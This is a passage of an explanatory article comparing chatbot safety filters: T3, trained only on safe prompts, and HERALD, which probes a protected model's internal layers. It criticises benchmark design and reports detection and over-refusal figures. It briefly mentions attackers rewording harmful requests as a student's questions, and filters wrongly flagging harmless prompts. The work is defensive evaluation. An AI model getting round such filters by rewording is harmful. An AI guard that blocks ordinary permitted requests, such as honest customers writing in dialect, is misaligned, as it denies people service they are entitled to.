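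The harmful items came from OffensEval and the safe ones from the instruction sets, so a filter that could only tell tweets from instructions would do just as well. A test for harm would need both offensive and inoffensive tweets. The protocol was similar for the other benchmarks, so the same doubt applies to the results across languages. T3 was trained on English prompts, and its AUROC was about 0.98 in each of 14 languages on one benchmark. If the safe examples in that test were also in English, a filter that flagged every prompt in another language would produce a similar result.

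Results are much weaker on text with less obvious differences in style. On pairs of chatbot replies from one source, where people preferred one reply to the other, T3 and every other method had an AUROC of about 0.5. Ganguly and colleagues blame the data, because some of the preferred replies contain lists of profanities and the two replies in a pair are often almost identical. The pairs are therefore an unfair test of harm detection, but the result does confirm that T3 needs the two sets of text to differ in distribution. On XSTest, whose prompts are short, plain questions, the two versions of T3 had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.68, compared with 0.84 for DuoGuard. T3 did much better on AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful instructions, with an AUROC of up to 0.97.

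The best evidence that T3 detects more than style comes from tests of over-refusal. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that sound harmful, and a filter that reacted to anything odd should block most of them. At the threshold that caught 95% of harmful prompts, the better version of T3 flagged 22.2% of these harmless ones, compared with 43.5% for DuoGuard and 53.2% for PolyGuard. LlamaGuard3-1B, another trained filter, flagged only 14.8%. T3 also detected harmful requests that attackers had reworded as a student's questions, with an AUROC of 0.98, although these requests were all reworded by one method, which may leave a recognisable style.

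So T3 does more than recognise tweets, but it is unclear how much of its success comes from recognising harm. Ganguly and colleagues say that it works when safe and harmful prompts occupy separate regions and fails when those regions overlap. They suggest using it as a fast first screen and passing borderline prompts to a model that can reason about intent. At the imaginary bank, a filter trained only on safe messages in standard English might well block the Glasgow customer.

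### Filters trained on harm

A filter that learns from labelled examples of harm has the opposite problem, because it has to recognise harm in forms it has not seen. Since it is a classifier, the relevant test is whether it generalises. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, ran this test on HERALD, a filter that reads the internal state of the chatbot it protects.

At each layer of the model, HERALD finds the direction that best separates the embeddings of harmful prompts from those of safe ones. It then measures how far a new prompt's embedding lies along that direction. For harmful prompts, the measurement starts near zero and rises steadily through the layers, while for safe ones it stays flat or wavers. HERALD summarises these measurements in seven numbers, including the final value and the first layer where the measurement passes a set level. A very small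 network uses these numbers to decide whether the prompt is harmful.

The researchers trained HERALD on one dataset, WildGuardMix, and tested it without retraining on held-out prompts from that dataset and on seven other datasets. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 with OLMo2-7B as the protected model. Guard D had the highest average of the four trained filters they used for comparison.

| Test set | HERALD | Guard D |
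|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (ID) | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| WildJailbreak | 98.4 | 96.4 |
| HarmBench | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| XSTest | 95.8 | 93.9 |
| Aegis | 88.7 | 88.4 |
| ToxicChat | 74.6 | 78.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 73.1 | 81.5 |

HERALD's scores on the seven unfamiliar datasets range from 73.1 to 99.5, so their average of 89.6, which is slightly above its ID score, doesn't show that it holds up under every shift. Some of the highest scores are on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which contain only harmful requests, so a filter that flagged everything would catch them all. ToxicChat, which consists of messages that real users sent to a chatbot, is closer to what an operator would face, and HERALD scored 13 points below its ID result there. Mohammad and Bayazıt say HERALD trails the best guard on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation by 2 to 4 points, but the gaps in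 their table are 4.3 and 8.4.

HERALD scores 95.8 on XSTest, while T3 performs near chance. These results are not directly comparable because the metrics differ and the two teams may have set up the test differently. Still, labelled examples of harm probably help most when harmful and harmless prompts look alike.

An operator choosing between the two designs needs harmless and harmful messages from the same unfamiliar source. The bank could collect ordinary requests in Scots and have its staff write fraudulent ones in the same dialect. A filter like T3 might flag both kinds, which would stop the fraud but also turn away honest customers. A trained filter might let both through if all its examples of fraud were in standard English.
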